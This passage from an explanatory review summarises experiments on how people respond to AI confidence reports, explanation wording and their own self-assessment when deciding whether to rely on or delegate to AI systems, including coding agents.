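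The researchers suggest that the self-assessment helped people judge slightly better when to trust the model than reported confidence did, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Questionnaires showed no significant differences in how much people trusted the model or thought they understood it. As in the driving experiment, the reports affected people's behavior more than their stated views of the machine.

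### When the stated confidence is too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. Participants looked at a photo and decided whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

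The two experiments had 126 people each. In the first, people practised on ten photos without learning which answers were correct. In the second, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. People in both experiments got no feedback on the 30 photos that followed. "Gain" in the table is the average improvement from people's first answers to their final ones, in percentage points.

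| AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration, no help | Gain, no help | Noticed, with warning and feedback | Gain, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 6.5 | 76% | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | | 11.9 | | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 7.2 | 74% | 8.0 |

Without help, most people thought the miscalibrated AI's confidence was about right. They followed the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time and the underconfident AI's 40% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated one. People using the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, while those using the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. People therefore gained more from the calibrated AI because they were better at relying on it when its advice was correct and not when it was wrong.

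A 10-point error may have mattered so much because it changed how the AI seemed to compare with the person. Without help, people were right about 65% of the time on these photos. An AI that is right 70% of the time is slightly better, but showing 60% makes it look worse than people, and showing 80% makes it look much better.

The warning and feedback helped most people recognize the miscalibration, but their own accuracy hardly improved. People warned about the overconfident AI adopted its advice only 46% of the time. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. They also came to doubt the AI's accuracy, although it hadn't changed.

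The warning may have contributed by exaggerating the AI's overconfidence. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off a displayed 80% would get 60% and conclude that their own judgement was better. This can't be the whole explanation, because people warned about the underconfident AI should also have relied on it much more, and they didn't.

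A manager would do better to correct an agent's forecasts before anyone sees them, for example with Platt scaling, than to display inflated forecasts with a warning. The experiment probably covers only mild overconfidence. Every coding agent that Kaddour and colleagues tested overestimated its chances of success by at least 35 points before starting work. People might notice a gap that large sooner, but it would lead to many more bad assignments until they did.

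Li and colleagues varied the average level of confidence, while the HRL experiment with two classifiers compared confidence signals that differed in how well they identified errors. In both studies, users relied on the AI more appropriately when the signal was better, so calibration and discrimination each seem to matter to users.

An AI's reported confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. In Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues' *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, 20 people allocated resources during a simulated pandemic with one of two AI partners. The partners made identical decisions, but one reported 10 points more confidence. People paired with the more confident partner gradually became more confident too, though neither their own performance nor the team's improved. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect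 on performance.

### How wording and length change belief

Language models usually express confidence in words, and people have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Across the main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o with short explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

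The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. These readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then varied the explanations. People gave the lowest estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher ones when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it began with "I am sure". Estimates were also higher for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than for short ones of 24 to 34 words, and lowest for a bare statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help people identify errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due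 to chance.

If an agent attaches a detailed plan to its forecast, a manager may believe the forecast more because the plan is long, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth and improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match, so no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers says developers can train models to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty.

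Better judgement didn't lead to better decisions, however. When people chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, matching the wording didn't improve their accuracy. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is probably wrong is of little use to someone who can't find the right one, but a manager with a capable colleague to turn to could gain more from it.

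A confidence signal that works well overall can still fail on particular kinds of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw GPT-5-mini's answers to parts of a question, with a green badge on the confident answers and an orange badge on those where the person had to contribute. The best confidence measure tested had an AUROC of 0.81 across all tasks, but every measure scored about 0.50 on adversarial safety tasks, where the badges would be no better than chance at showing people which answers to check. The measures also required the model to answer each question 20 times, which would be expensive for a long coding job.

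### People who misjudge their own ability

Whether to delegate a task to an agent depends partly on the alternative. A manager who could fix a bug herself has to compare the agent's chance of success with her own, which she may misjudge.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study of 249 people who answered logic questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes and explained the right answers made their self-assessments more accurate. It also seemed to help people who had overrated themselves rely on the AI more appropriately, though the paper describes the improvement as limited and not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse afterwards. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel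 superior to the AI, so they took less of its good advice.

People often overestimate their own judgment. In Cau and Spano's *Beyond Awareness* (2025), 91% of 128 people who predicted incomes without AI were overconfident, and fewer than 1% were underconfident. A second study with 159 people found that telling participants they were overconfident didn't by itself improve their later decisions. Those who also got AI advice became more accurate, but mostly because they agreed with the AI more rather than because they had learned when to question it.

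The strongest evidence that self-knowledge improves delegation comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*. Participants decided whether to hand each case to the AI before seeing its prediction, as a manager does, but they received no forecast of the AI's success. In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents each predicted the listing prices of four apartments. One group first saw charts of how the AI generally used features such as size and year of construction, while the other, a comparison group, received no explanations.

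| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' confidence in their own predictions | 54% | 44% |
| Predictions within 10% of the listing price | 11% | 14% |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on cases they kept | €478,000 | €290,000 |
| Average error on cases they delegated | €130,000 | €92,000 |
| Average error overall | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The agents became less sure of themselves and delegated more, but they didn't get significantly better at predicting prices or significantly change their opinion of the AI's accuracy. Delegating more would by itself have reduced the overall error to about €290,000, assuming the average errors on kept and delegated cases stayed the same. The rest of the improvement is consistent with agents choosing better which apartments to delegate, handing over those they would have priced badly. The explanations gave no such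 benefit when agents had to decide without seeing an apartment's details.

Even so, the AI alone had an average error of €114,000. The agents would have done better to delegate everything to it, which means much of what they needed was to rely on it more.

A second experiment, with 200 finance and insurance workers who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, gave smaller effects in the same direction. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1% and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. The explanations lowered people's confidence by 6.5 points on loans that most people find hard to predict and by 3.6 points on easier ones. Their confidence was still only about 5 points higher on the easier loans, although an earlier group had been right on 80.5% of those and 46.2% of the hard ones.

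Users' beliefs about the AI can be just as inaccurate, and they are slow to change. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for grammar checks, travel plans and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but people carried their expectations over. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people changed their estimates about half as much as the evidence justified, so they would typically lower an estimate from 80% to about 70% when an agent's failures justified lowering it to 60%. These beliefs largely determined whether people accepted the assistant's output, so a manager who has seen an agent write good documentation may trust it too much with a difficult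 bug.

### Stakes, feedback and visible failure

These experiments are hard to compare with the robot studies because mistakes had different consequences. A driver whose robot entered a crater lost every point for that task, while a wrong photo label was one error among thirty. Participants in the study by Collins and colleagues gave accuracy about twice as much weight, relative to enjoyment, when the stakes were high, so people may respond more strongly to a forecast on an important job than they did in the low-stakes experiments.

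The amount of feedback also varied. The people who predicted incomes learned the right answer every time and could have noticed that some high figures were misleading. The estate agents learned nothing until the end. Drivers saw each outcome on the screen, but only four of those outcomes came with reports.

A failed software change can look finished, so the failure is harder to notice than when a robot ends up in a crater. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a reviewing model rated the faulty dark-mode setting as probably correct, and a busy manager might also have approved it. If nobody discovers such failures for weeks, the manager has little reason to doubt the agent's next forecast. Overconfident coding agents could therefore mislead people for longer than overconfident robots.

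But a manager can often let an agent try to fix a bug in a copy of the code, where little is lost if it fails. If a failure loses a tenth of what a success gains, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 9%. All three agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study succeeded more often than that, so a manager would have been right to let any of them try a typical task, no matter how much it overestimated its chances, as long as good tests would catch the failures.
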